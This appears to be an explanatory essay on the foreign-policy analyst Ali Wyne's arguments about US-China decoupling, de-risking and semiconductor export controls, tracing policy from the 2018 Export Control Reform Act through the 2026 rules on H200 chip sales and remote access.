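# Ali Wyne on US-China technology rivalry, decoupling and export controls

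## Who Ali Wyne is and what the argument over technology and China is about

Ali Wyne is an American foreign-policy analyst who writes about US-China relations. Since January 2024 he has been the senior research and advocacy adviser on the subject at the International Crisis Group, an organisation that works to prevent wars. Much of his writing concerns how many of its economic and technological ties to China the United States should cut and what it would gain by cutting them, which Washington has argued over since the late 2010s. Wyne accepts that some ties should be cut but doubts that doing so can stop China's progress. He wants the United States to compete mainly by strengthening itself while it keeps talking to Beijing.

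He came to the subject through research jobs. He started at the Carnegie Endowment in 2008, working for the China scholars Minxin Pei and Michael Swaine, and then assisted Graham Allison at Harvard, according to ChinaFile, an Asia Society online magazine that has published him since 2018. Later he helped Robert Blackwill and Jennifer Harris research *War by Other Means* (2016), a book on the use of economic tools in foreign policy. He was a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, from 2017 to 2020 and a senior analyst at Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, from 2020 to 2023.

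Wyne's current job is partly advocacy. He follows China policy in Congress and the executive branch. According to Crisis Group's staff page *Ali Wyne*, he also helps draft the organisation's recommendations for easing tensions between Washington and Beijing and promotes them to policymakers. That role is relevant when weighing his views, but it doesn't account for them, since he had published the core of them by the spring of 2020, while he was still at RAND.

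His book, *America's Great-Power Opportunity* (2022), covers US foreign policy broadly and criticises "great-power competition", the idea with which the first Trump administration put China and Russia at the centre of American strategy. In *Is America's foreign policy too reactive around China?*, a China Project podcast interview from August 2022, Wyne called the idea reasonably sound as a description but much weaker as a guide to policy. He argued that it encourages the United States to react to its rivals everywhere, overrates their strategic skill, and makes any cooperation with them look like weakness. He would start with Washington's own decisions, because those are all it fully controls. The host, Kaiser Kuo, doubted that any government could avoid reacting to events. Wyne conceded this and argued instead for a better balance.

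His main texts on the China question, in order:

- Spring 2020: *How to Think about Potentially Decoupling from China*, in *The Washington Quarterly*, on how far US pressure can slow China and whether other countries would help.
- May 2020: *A New U.S. "Consensus" on China May Not Be as Solid as It Appears*, in ChinaFile, on the gap between distrusting China and knowing what to do about it.
- October 2020: *Four Principles to Guide U.S. Policy Toward China*, for the Carnegie Endowment, written as the pandemic was souring relations.
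- July 2022: *The Evolving Geopolitics of Economic Interdependence between the United States and China*, in *Asia Policy*, on why both governments came to distrust their economic ties.
- July 2023: *The Dangers of Detachment*, in *Foreign Affairs*, on why economic independence could make the world more dangerous.
- July 2024: *Questioning the presumption of a US "consensus" on China policy*, for the Brookings Institution, with Ryan Hass, who directs its China centre.
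- April 2025: *Three Potential Pitfalls of Trump's Approach to China*, in ChinaFile, on the second Trump administration.
- February 2026: the interview *Ali Wyne on the Rupture in the China Consensus*, in The Wire China, on what that administration had done to the supposed agreement.

### Decoupling, de-risking and interdependence

Suppose a country buys batteries, phones and military chips from a rival. The two are interdependent because the country needs the goods and the rival needs the orders, so a break would hurt both. Decoupling would mean deliberately ending all three purchases and, in a thorough version, investment and research ties as well. Partial decoupling would end only the purchases of military chips, because the country does not want a rival's parts in its weapons. De-risking could leave the phone purchases unchanged and would start with the batteries. The country would keep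 importing them but would also find a second supplier or build a factory at home, so that the rival could not shut down the country's car plants by withholding batteries.

Partial decoupling and de-risking overlap in practice, and politicians use the terms loosely. Roughly, countries pursue partial decoupling because they fear what trade allows a rival to do, and de-risking because they fear losing the trade. Trade runs in both directions, and the best-known American measures restrict what companies may sell to China rather than what Americans may buy from it.

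Wyne often says "selective" where others say "partial". He defined selective decoupling for ChinaFile in 2020 as "unwinding certain aspects of interdependence", and pointed out that even its supporters disagreed over which sectors to decouple, how far and how fast.

Wyne writes that from the American opening to China in the 1970s until Donald Trump's election in 2016, both governments largely regarded their economic ties as a stabilising force in a relationship that had little else to hold it together. By 2022 each increasingly saw those ties as a "vector of vulnerability". He attributes the American shift to the 2008–9 financial crisis, the hollowing-out of manufacturing that the pandemic exposed, and alarm at China's growing power. Beijing had doubts about American economic management, and the 2018 tariffs and the pressure on Chinese technology companies turned those doubts into a drive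 for self-reliance.

Yet Wyne concludes that the two economies had separated less than talk of decoupling suggested. Goods trade between them rose from $557.2 billion in 2019 to $657.4 billion in 2021, and he cites a survey of three hundred companies by the American Chamber of Commerce in China in which 83% were not considering moving manufacturing out of the country. He is right about trade as a whole, but total trade can rise while trade in one sector is cut sharply, and the cuts in advanced chips were already under way.

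### How an export control works

The United States generally requires companies to get a licence to sell advanced chips to China, rather than banning the sales outright. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by Congress's audit agency, describes the procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and defines them by technical specifications. A company that wants to ship a listed chip to China applies to the bureau for a licence. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State review the application, and if they disagree, the case can go through a series of committees and as far as the president. The bureau has 90 days to decide or to refer the matter upwards. Under the advanced chip rules, it starts from a "presumption of denial", so applicants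 should expect a refusal unless they produce enough evidence to overcome it.

A second tool, the Entity List, restricts sales by buyer. It names foreign companies and people whom a committee of US officials judges to be acting against American security or foreign-policy interests. Suppliers need a licence to sell a listed firm goods that they might ship freely to an unlisted competitor. The list's weakness is that it covers only the companies and subsidiaries it names. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of ChangXin Memory Technologies, a leading Chinese memory-chip maker that stayed off the list and could keep buying American chipmaking equipment.

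Neither tool would do much about a chip that a factory in Taiwan makes for a Chinese customer, since the chip never passes through the United States. Washington covers such cases with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to certain goods made abroad if the manufacturer used specified American technology or software, or if the plant or a major part of it is itself a product of such technology. The rule is effective because so few firms supply the industry. *Where the Chips Fall*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the American firms Synopsys and Cadence as leaders in chip-design software, and three more American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, among the main makers of chipmaking equipment. It also lists ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, so the controls came to depend on diplomacy as well as law.

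### From the 2018 act to the end of 2024

The Export Control Reform Act became law on 13 August 2018 as part of a defence authorisation act. It required the president to set up a process for identifying "emerging" technologies that needed control. Exporting such technology to China would require at least a licence, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). In *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, lawyers at Akin Gump advised companies in fields such as advanced computing and microelectronics to start preparing their comments. The act had a slow start, but according to GAO, the comments that the Commerce Department collected in 2018 informed the chip rules of 2022.

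The first big target was Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. The U.S. Department of Commerce put it on the Entity List with 68 of its affiliates on 16 May 2019. Four days later, the department's *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019) announced a 90-day licence that let suppliers keep existing Huawei phones and rural broadband networks running.

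Huawei adapted by continuing to design chips with American software and having factories outside the United States make them on American machines. In May 2020, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* announced that officials were extending the foreign direct product rule to chips made abroad to Huawei's designs, in order to end this practice. The rule still didn't cover chips that Huawei bought but other firms had designed. In August, the department's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* announced that officials were extending the rule to those chips and adding another 38 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List.

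The Biden administration extended export controls from selected Chinese firms to the whole country. In September 2022 its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had long used export controls to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and would now seek as large a lead as possible. The rule of 7 October 2022 then required licences for advanced AI chips, items for Chinese supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips. Americans also needed a licence to help with certain advanced chip production in China, even if they could not tell what the chips were for. Officials described the approach as "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few technologies.

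A Chinese chipmaker that could not buy from Applied Materials might still buy from ASML or Tokyo Electron, so Washington pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to match its rules. Japan issued new licence requirements on 23 May 2023, which took effect on 23 July. They do not formally single out China, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. The Dutch requirement took effect on 1 September, and the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, justified it on national security grounds in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). Wyne has said that the Biden administration spent "an enormous amount of diplomatic energy" persuading the two countries.

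Companies adapted to the chip rule much as Huawei had adapted to the blacklist. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made versions for China that fell just under the 2022 limits. In October 2023 the Commerce Department revised the limits to cover some of them, using a chip's total processing performance and its performance density. According to the Congressional Research Service, in December 2024 the department restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on, extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment, and added 140 Chinese entities to the blacklist.

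### Agreement on the problem, disagreement on the remedy

Wyne has disputed since Trump's first term that there is a bipartisan consensus on China. Many observers take the consensus as proven because two administrations from opposing parties built these controls, the second adding to the work of the first. Wyne argues that Washington came close to agreeing that China is America's main competitor and that policy has to change, but never agreed on how to change it.

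He made the case at length for ChinaFile in May 2020, when American distrust of China was very high. A Pew survey that March had found 66% of Americans with an unfavourable view of the country, and members of Congress had introduced 62 bills related to it since the start of February. Wyne did not dispute this distrust, but he had argued in *The Washington Quarterly* that spring that talk of consensus "conflates momentum of sentiment with clarity of direction". In ChinaFile he pointed to inconsistencies in what the government was doing. Some of Trump's trade negotiators were pressing China to open its markets to American investors, which would have tied the economies closer together, while others wanted to separate them. Trump had warned in February against applying export controls too strictly. In the same month that the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules against Huawei, it was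 reportedly preparing another rule to let American firms work with Huawei on 5G standards.

In their 2024 Brookings essay, Wyne and Hass still found disputes over China policy at every level. They wrote it under a president who ran a far steadier policy, so these disputes are harder to blame on an unusually disorderly White House than the confusion of 2020 was. Some participants wanted to revoke China's normal trade status and attempt decoupling. Others replied that this would damage the American economy and leave the causes of tension untouched, and the advocates of de-risking disagreed among themselves about how much to cut. Participants also disagreed on whether to promise explicitly to defend Taiwan, and on whether the United States should try to "win" the competition, if necessary by seeing the Communist Party fall, or plan to manage it indefinitely.

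In the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022), the analyst Jon Bateman describes three camps: restrictionists who want dramatic cuts in technological ties, cooperationists who think the ties mostly benefit America, and centrists who want narrow controls and heavy investment at home. Wyne fits best among the centrists. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, writes in the foreword that many people he talks to in Washington favour some separation. But when he asks whether that means cutting 15% of the ties or 85%, he finds less clarity and agreement the further he probes.

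Still, the history of the controls complicates Wyne's argument. Between 2018 and 2024, the people with the power to restrict advanced chips largely agreed on the remedy. He and Hass partly concede this when they note that the debates are more visible in Congress and among outside experts than inside the executive branch, where the president and a few advisers have the most influence. The narrower claim that officials agreed on controls without settling their purpose still holds, and it seems to me stronger. A lead of two generations, the largest possible lead and a halt to China's progress are different aims, and each would call for a different set of controls.

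By February 2026 Wyne thought that even agreement on the diagnosis was weakening. He told The Wire China that Trump does not share the view that the rivalry is zero-sum, ideological and possibly existential, and complains mainly about the trade surplus and fentanyl ingredients. Wyne called it ironic that the second Trump administration was undoing the alleged consensus that the first had introduced. He sees room in this for "a fresh conversation" about China, though people who want to cut far more ties than he does have the same opening. He wants specialists to spend the years before January 2029 working out a policy that the next president could use.

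## Partial decoupling: what the United States can gain by cutting ties

Wyne gave his fullest account of decoupling in "How to Think about Potentially Decoupling from China", which appeared in *The Washington Quarterly* in spring 2020. By then the Trump administration had imposed steep tariffs on Chinese goods, and Congress had widened the government's powers to screen Chinese investment. Wyne wanted policymakers to work out what such pressure could achieve before they applied more of it. He asked them to consider four questions:

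- How much can the United States influence China's economic development on its own?
- Will middle powers, meaning influential countries other than the two rivals, side with the United States in the long term?
- How likely is China to displace the United States as the leading power?
- Might China's rise push the United States to renew itself?

Wyne doubts that rivalry alone will renew the United States, and he thinks China is unlikely to displace it. Whether cutting ties is worthwhile depends more on how much leverage Washington has and whether other countries will add theirs.

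Wyne concludes that "selective, considered decoupling" might make the United States more competitive, but that a "more sweeping, impatient severance" could work to Beijing's advantage and endanger cooperation that both countries need. The only cut he specifies is to imports, where he wants American companies to rearrange their supply chains so that the most sensitive technologies rely less on Chinese components. He offers no test for which technologies qualify, and he describes the harm from cutting too much in far more detail than the gains from cutting the right amount. *Partial Disengagement* (2020), which *The Washington Quarterly* also published that year, presented a limited separation as a complete strategy for economic competition. Wyne's more modest aim was to slow down a policy that was moving faster than the thinking behind it.

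### Can the United States slow China on its own?

Wyne did not deny that Washington could hurt China, but he doubted that short-term pain would give the United States a lasting advantage. The average American tariff on Chinese goods peaked at 21% in the autumn of 2019, and Chinese exports to the United States fell by 12.5% that year. But Chinese exporters made up for the lost sales in the European Union and Southeast Asia, and at the end of 2019 China's share of world exports was slightly higher than when the first tariffs took effect in mid-2018.

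Huawei was his other main example. The company had record sales of $122 billion in 2019, even though the United States added it to the Entity List in May. According to reports that December, its latest phone contained no American parts, though until recently many observers had thought the company could not do without them.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. An exporter that loses an American customer because of tariffs can look for a German one, but a chipmaker that loses the only supplier of a particular machine because of export controls may have nowhere else to go. China's share of world exports shows how well its firms coped with tariffs, but it is little evidence of how they would cope without foreign technology. Wyne's own figures suggest that this would be much harder, since foreign companies were expected to provide 82.5% of China's semiconductors in 2020. Huawei's record year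 also came before the Commerce Department's tougher rules of May and August 2020, when the blacklist still had large gaps.

More importantly, Wyne argued that American pressure hastens Chinese self-reliance. The Communist Party had told government offices to remove foreign computer equipment and software by 2022, and more Chinese observers were beginning to see interdependence as a liability. He also thought that either camp among Trump's negotiators might strengthen China. Opening China's markets further would make it a better place to do business, while attempts at separation were pushing it to innovate and find other customers.

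By July 2022 Wyne gave the controls more credit, writing in *Asia Policy* that American export controls were constraining China's ability to develop leading-edge chips. He attributed the limited results of Trump's campaign against Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to Washington's acting largely alone while also putting economic pressure on its allies. That leaves open the possibility that several governments could do better by jointly restricting a few critical goods. He sounded more doubtful again in December 2025, when he quoted Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, in a piece for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Raimondo had said that officials once expected to hobble Huawei but that it was now "stronger than ever".

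### Would China have sought self-reliance anyway?

Wyne anticipated the objection that China would have reduced its dependence on the United States whatever Washington did. He replied that China had been doing so gradually, while still believing that some interdependence served its interests. American pressure changed that belief and sped up the effort, so the United States might face a stronger competitor sooner.

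John Lee, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute and a former adviser to Australia's foreign minister, thinks China began decoupling before the United States did. In a 2022 monograph for the institute, he argued that China had explicitly pursued decoupling on its own terms for at least a decade. According to a Hudson newsletter, he also claims that these policies helped persuade the Trump administration to adopt its own. The Japanese journalist Katsuji Nakazawa (2023), in *Xi, not Trump, started on path to decoupling*, dates the start to November 2012, when Xi Jinping reportedly told a party congress that the United States was "hijacking" China's economy. However, Xi spoke behind closed doors, and Nakazawa relies on a retired party veteran for the claim that these remarks started the separation.

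The public record is better evidence, and it goes back further. *Global Supply Chains, Economic Decoupling, and U.S.-China Relations, Part 2* (2020), from the Washington think tank CNAS, traces China's push for self-sufficiency in chosen sectors to a science and technology programme of the mid-2000s. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), a report for the US Chamber of Commerce, shows that funding for that programme's "megaprojects" rose from 6 billion yuan in 2008 to 33 billion in 2009 and then to about 50 billion a year. The Made in China 2025 plan, issued in 2015, set a target of 70% self-sufficiency in core components and basic materials within ten years. By 2017 the state had set up nearly 800 investment funds worth a combined 2.2 trillion yuan to support industrial innovation. China did all this before Trump's first tariffs, and "gradually" understates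 its push for self-sufficiency.

Even so, Wyne has a point about timing, because most Chinese policymakers, companies and scientists did not favour a push for more self-reliance before the trade war, according to an August article in The Diplomat (2025). Alibaba and Tencent worked on chip design but left production to South Korean or Taiwanese firms. The restrictions on Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, then rallied them behind a national effort. An April article in The Diplomat (2025) describes high-tech firms starting research programmes because they feared losing access to foreign technology.

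A company that can buy the best foreign chip has little reason to buy a worse Chinese one, even if Beijing wants it to, so Chinese chipmakers struggle to find the customers they need to improve. The risk of a US blacklist gives the company a reason to switch to Chinese chips. Beijing had the ambition and the money before 2018, and American pressure helped create demand for the chips.

But greater effort does not guarantee faster results. Boullenois and colleagues found that by 2025 China had reduced many of its import dependencies, but largely by pressing foreign firms to produce inside the country. Chinese companies still lagged well behind the leaders in advanced semiconductors. To show that American pressure had produced a stronger competitor sooner, Wyne would have to weigh China's extra effort against the time its firms lost because they lacked foreign technology. The 2020 essay doesn't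 make this comparison, so its argument about timing is incomplete.

The dispute affects how fast Washington should move. Writing in The Hill, Lee called partial decoupling inevitable and asked only whether it would happen on America's terms or China's. He wants the United States to act quickly and with its allies, and he thinks Beijing hopes for a cautious, gradual response. Wyne recommends such a response, with "incremental adjustments, not impulsive recalibrations". American leverage will shrink while Washington deliberates if Lee is right, but using that leverage will make it shrink faster if Wyne is right, because each restriction gives China another reason to find a substitute. Tellis (2023) offers some support for Wyne's worry in *Reshaping Economic Interdependence*, noting that weaker trade links with the United States may increase China's strategic autonomy.

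### Will middle powers follow?

Lee's plan needs allies, and Wyne doubted that they would agree to more than parts of it. In 2020 he expected countries to make many separate military, diplomatic and economic decisions over the years, siding with Washington on some and with Beijing on the rest. He rejected the common idea that they would one day have to choose between the two.

Japan was his best example. It was strengthening its military ties with the United States while discussing a free-trade agreement with China and South Korea. It was also negotiating to join the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a 15-country Asian trade pact that includes China, and seeking a bigger role for its companies in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Wyne reasoned that if America's closest ally in the region behaved like this, Washington could hardly expect others to follow its lead.

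He thought American policy made matters worse. The Obama administration had lobbied against the China-backed Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which still attracted 57 founding members, including many US allies. The Trump administration warned Italy not to endorse the Belt and Road, and Italy became the first G7 country to do so. In both cases Washington asked its allies to turn down a Chinese offer without making a comparable one. It was also in trade disputes with many of them. It had threatened to withdraw troops from Japan and South Korea unless they paid about five times as much towards the cost, and to impose tariffs on British, French and German cars.

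His other prominent example was Britain, which decided in January 2020 to let Huawei play a limited role in its 5G networks despite heavy American pressure. But by October, as Wyne reported for Carnegie, Britain had pledged to remove all Huawei equipment from those networks by 2027, and France had announced rules that would in effect phase it out by 2028.

The reversal complicates both halves of his argument. In May, between the two British decisions, the Commerce Department had restricted chips made abroad to Huawei's designs, which made the company a less dependable supplier. So a measure Washington took alone may have helped change an ally's mind. Wyne's own explanation stressed China's early handling of the pandemic, its tightening control over Hong Kong and its trade restrictions on Australia after Canberra requested an inquiry into the origins of the virus. He concluded that China was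 contributing to its own encirclement.

Wyne still saw little evidence that allies would join a broad coalition to contain China, though they might cooperate on 5G or intelligence. He added that allied governments need to look as if they are acting independently, because their voters dislike seeing them obey American demands. The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023 fit this prediction well, since they covered one sector and each government adopted its own rules.

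Wyne was more accurate about the general pattern than about Britain. He noted in 2022 that eleven members of Asia's regional trade pact with China had also joined the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a looser arrangement that the United States had just launched. Tellis similarly found Indo-Pacific states trying to diversify away from China without giving up the ties that benefit them. Washington may need only a few of these countries to cooperate on a small number of sensitive goods, but it would need nearly all of them for a sweeping break. Otherwise, Chinese companies could sell elsewhere, as they did in 2019. Brookings' *Refocusing the China debate* argued that Washington could not expect partners to take serious risks unless it assured them of support when China retaliated.

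### How far the two economies have separated

Wyne argued in *Asia Policy* that the two economies were still closely tied. He pointed to the growth in goods trade between 2019 and 2021 and to the American Chamber of Commerce survey, in which most companies were not considering a move out of China. He expected countries such as Mexico and Vietnam to gain a larger role in supply chains, but slowly. One analyst he cited thought only 5% to 10% of advanced manufacturing would leave China within five years. Another thought production networks would need two decades to shift enough to make China noticeably less central.

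The survey was a weaker guide than the trade figures. A chamber of commerce in China mostly hears from companies that have stayed there, and a company with no plans to move an existing factory may still build its next one in Vietnam.

Wyne's finding no longer holds for direct trade in the way it did in 2022. In September 2024 the American goods deficit with China was $31.8 billion, according to *U.S. Trade Deficit with China Shrinks in September*, published by the Coalition for Prosperous America, a group that campaigns on trade. A year later it was smaller than the deficits with Mexico, Vietnam and Ireland. TrendForce's *United States* (2026), a data note from a market research firm, puts it at $41.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, or about $14 billion a month. These numbers are not directly comparable with Wyne's totals, because a deficit is the gap between imports and exports.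 But the monthly deficit has fallen by more than half, and TrendForce also describes a structural cooling of direct trade.

Americans have not stopped importing, however. Total US imports of goods and services in the first seven months of 2026 were 1.9% higher than a year earlier, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *July 2026 Press Highlights* (2026) lists record monthly imports of goods from five places:

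| Source of US imports | July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mexico | $60.5 billion |
| Vietnam | $26.4 billion |
| Taiwan | $25.7 billion |
| South Korea | $16.7 billion |
| Thailand | $14.0 billion |

Some of this trade probably used to come from China, but demand for computing hardware must also explain part of the records. Imports of computers and computer accessories rose by $13.5 billion between June and July, more than the net increase in all goods imports.

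Buying from Vietnam also does not necessarily end dependence on China. *Trump actually started to decouple America from China*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that a real separation has begun, but takes seriously the sceptics' suggestion that Chinese companies send goods through Vietnamese ports under a "Made in Vietnam" label. Goods that are actually made in Vietnam can also depend on China if the factory assembles Chinese parts. The direct link between the American and Chinese economies is clearly weaker than it was in 2022. It is much harder to tell how much American buyers still rely on China through third countries, which matters more to a government worried about being cut off.

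### The 2025 tariffs and China's response

The sharpest test of Wyne's views on leverage came after Trump returned to office. In April 2025 Trump announced high tariffs on imports from most of the world, then raised those on China further. Wyne told The Wire China that the president and some of his advisers had expected China's economic problems to force it into concessions. Instead China retaliated, most effectively by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American carmakers and arms manufacturers cannot do without. China dominates both the mining and processing of these metals, and Wyne wrote for the Lowy Institute that meaningful diversification away from Chinese supply would probably take decades.

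He takes the episode as proof that Washington had overestimated its own leverage and underestimated China's. He thinks it gave Beijing a lasting advantage in negotiations, and expects deals in which China concedes less than the United States. His 2020 essay had mostly treated China as a country that could absorb pressure, and said little about its ability to apply pressure, which turned out to be at least as important. Boullenois and colleagues call this "reverse dependencies", and find that China has been extending them from simpler goods into electric vehicles, solar energy and telecommunications.

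The tariffs failed to force the concessions that Trump's team expected, but direct trade did shrink, so someone who wanted separation for its own sake could count 2025 as a partial success. Wyne can fairly count it as support for his warning about an impatient break, because the United States started a broad trade conflict before it had other sources for materials it badly needed. The same events also strengthen the case for cutting some ties. If China can halt American production lines by withholding a few metals, finding other suppliers is worth a great deal, even at higher prices. De-risking should therefore come first, because a government that has secured its own supplies can restrict trade with less fear of retaliation.

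Allies could shorten the wait by opening mines and processing plants, but they have become warier of the United States too. Many faced high American tariffs in 2025, and some faced American threats to annex their territory. Wyne says they now want to de-risk from Washington as well as Beijing. He thinks the leaders of Canada and the United Kingdom visited Beijing in early 2026 to gain some room for manoeuvre, and he doesn't think either country trusts China more than before.

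The United States and its allies could in principle form a bloc with several times China's output. Wyne thinks this comparison misleads people in Washington, because many of those allies no longer regard the United States as reliable. A friendlier president might repair some of the damage, but Wyne warned in 2020 that allies would have to plan for another "America First" leader, and Trump's return proved him right. An ally that fears American tariffs has good reason to keep trading with China, which gives Chinese exporters somewhere to sell when the American market closes.

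## Export controls and the "small yard, high fence"

In the phrase "small yard, high fence", the yard is the set of technologies a government protects, and the fence is the controls that make them hard to obtain. The phrase is popular partly because people who disagree about China can all use it, since hawks can stress the high fence and free traders the small yard.

The idea of a "small yard, high fence" predates the controls now associated with it. Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, who study Chinese technology policy, recommended it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018, soon after Congress passed the new export control act. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, took up the phrase in October 2022, just after the first nationwide chip rule. In April 2023 he told a Brookings audience that the measures were "tailored" and were not a technology blockade. But he had also said the United States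 should seek as large a lead as possible. Those aims conflict, because a government that wants the largest possible lead will keep finding more technologies that contribute to it.

In his spring 2020 essay, before Biden took office, Wyne endorsed a proposal by Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, for "a higher fence around a small yard of our most critical and sensitive technologies". Wyne offered it as a response to Chinese cyberespionage, so he was at least as concerned with the theft of technology as with its sale. His call for supply chains less reliant on China referred to the same undefined set of technologies.

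### Delaying China and stopping it

In the same essay, Wyne called it misguided to assume that export controls could "indefinitely stymie" Chinese innovation. He thought authoritarian countries could produce world-class technology. He also noted that research increasingly crosses borders, so Cold War-style restrictions might cut Americans off from discoveries made elsewhere.

In a July 2022 essay, Wyne judged that export controls were constraining China's leading-edge chips, and he called chip production the country's "principal Achilles' heel". The controls he was describing were much weaker than Biden's nationwide rule, which came three months later. In a December 2025 piece for the Lowy Institute, he cited the scholars Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, who conclude that the controls are failing to hold China back and "might actually be accelerating Chinese innovation through the scarcity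 they impose".

The 2020 and 2022 statements are consistent, since a chipmaker that can't buy the best machine may lose several years and still catch up. The 2025 statement is harder to reconcile with them. The scarcity that controls create might push Chinese engineers to innovate faster, even if their factories produced less than they would have with imported machines. But Lind and Mastanduno also say that the controls are failing, and Wyne doesn't explain whether he now thinks his 2022 judgement was wrong or whether China has since overcome the constraint. The view most consistent with all three statements is that controls delay China but also give it a reason to catch up sooner.

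Others have reached a similar position. The Internet Governance Project, which criticizes the controls in *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026), observes that the argument has moved from whether they can contain China to how long they can slow it down. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues, much as Wyne does, that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and wants to pair targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation at home.

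### Looser controls, then tighter ones

In his most recent argument about controls, Wyne responds to a change of policy under Trump. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to stay within the Biden-era limits. The second Trump administration banned its sale to China in the spring of 2025. That summer it lifted the ban and also approved a rival chip from AMD. According to Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, Beijing hadn't asked for the H20's release. By September, China's internet regulator was telling Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia chips.

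On 8 December 2025 the administration went much further and announced it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for a 25% fee. It kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips off limits. At a Council on Foreign Relations briefing the next day, Chris McGuire, the council's senior fellow for China and emerging technologies, said the H200 had six times the performance of the best chip then available to China (*The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, transcript, 2025).

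The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its rules to match in January. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters must have the chips tested in the United States, guard against unauthorised remote use and certify that American buyers have enough supply. Beijing was ambivalent about the offer, and Lawfare describes the Chinese government as both approving and throttling imports of the chips.

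Members of Congress were meanwhile trying to stop Chinese companies from renting similar chips abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that Washington was sending "mixed signals" about its aims. Staff losses may be part of the reason. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) had reported that specialists were leaving the Commerce Department, that tens of thousands of licence applications were stuck and that trade talks were taking priority over controls.

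In January 2026 Alan Estevez, who had run the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) under Biden, expected no significant change to the controls that year. In November, BIS made what Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) calls the biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term. BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

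Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule now requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips, or roughly 760 H200s. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked sites, and those already above it have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, though American-owned customers there are largely exempt.

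### Can Washington still ask its allies to help?

Wyne responded to the H200 decision in his February 2026 interview with The Wire China. His argument has four steps:

1. The Biden administration worked hard to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.
2. The United States has now decided to sell China advanced chips and profit from them.
3. It therefore can't credibly ask the Dutch and Japanese to make their own companies give up sales.
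4. Without that credibility, a joint system of controls will be "difficult, if not impossible" to rebuild.

The third step is questionable, because a country can sell chips and withhold the machines that make them without contradicting itself. Supporters of the H200 sales want to keep China dependent on American technology, and China has to keep buying chips if it can't build its own factories. Allies have a stronger complaint about fairness. Under this policy, Nvidia earns money in China and the US government takes a share of its sales, while ASML, the Dutch equipment maker, gives up revenue there. That makes it hard to persuade the Dutch government that the sacrifice for security is shared.

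Washington could reply that American equipment makers are losing sales too. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* warns that the controls will "cripple" them, and points out that this equipment is one of the few parts of the chip industry where Americans still do advanced manufacturing. But those losses also give Washington a reason to want Dutch and Japanese controls as strict as its own.

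The joint controls have not collapsed, although Wyne's talk of rebuilding also suggests that they have. In Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race with Relaxed US Controls* (2026), Estevez said that the equipment controls were still impairing China's ability to make cutting-edge chips and to scale up production. Extending the controls will be harder. In *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, Chen and Tozzi (2026) urge Washington to rally its partners for this, which Wyne thinks Washington has made difficult.

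Congress may instead try to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions, through Senate proposals described in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The MATCH Act would ban all exports to China of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which print circuit patterns onto chips. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects it to pass by the end of the year. Such a law would get around Wyne's objection, because Washington wouldn't need to persuade anyone. It would also give allies another reason to reduce their dependence on the United States, which he says they are already trying to do.

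His interview came nine months before the remote-access rule. The rule shows that Washington is willing to tighten controls again, but it left the January policy on H200 sales in place, so a Dutch official could still make the same complaint.

### A chip, a machine and a rented computer

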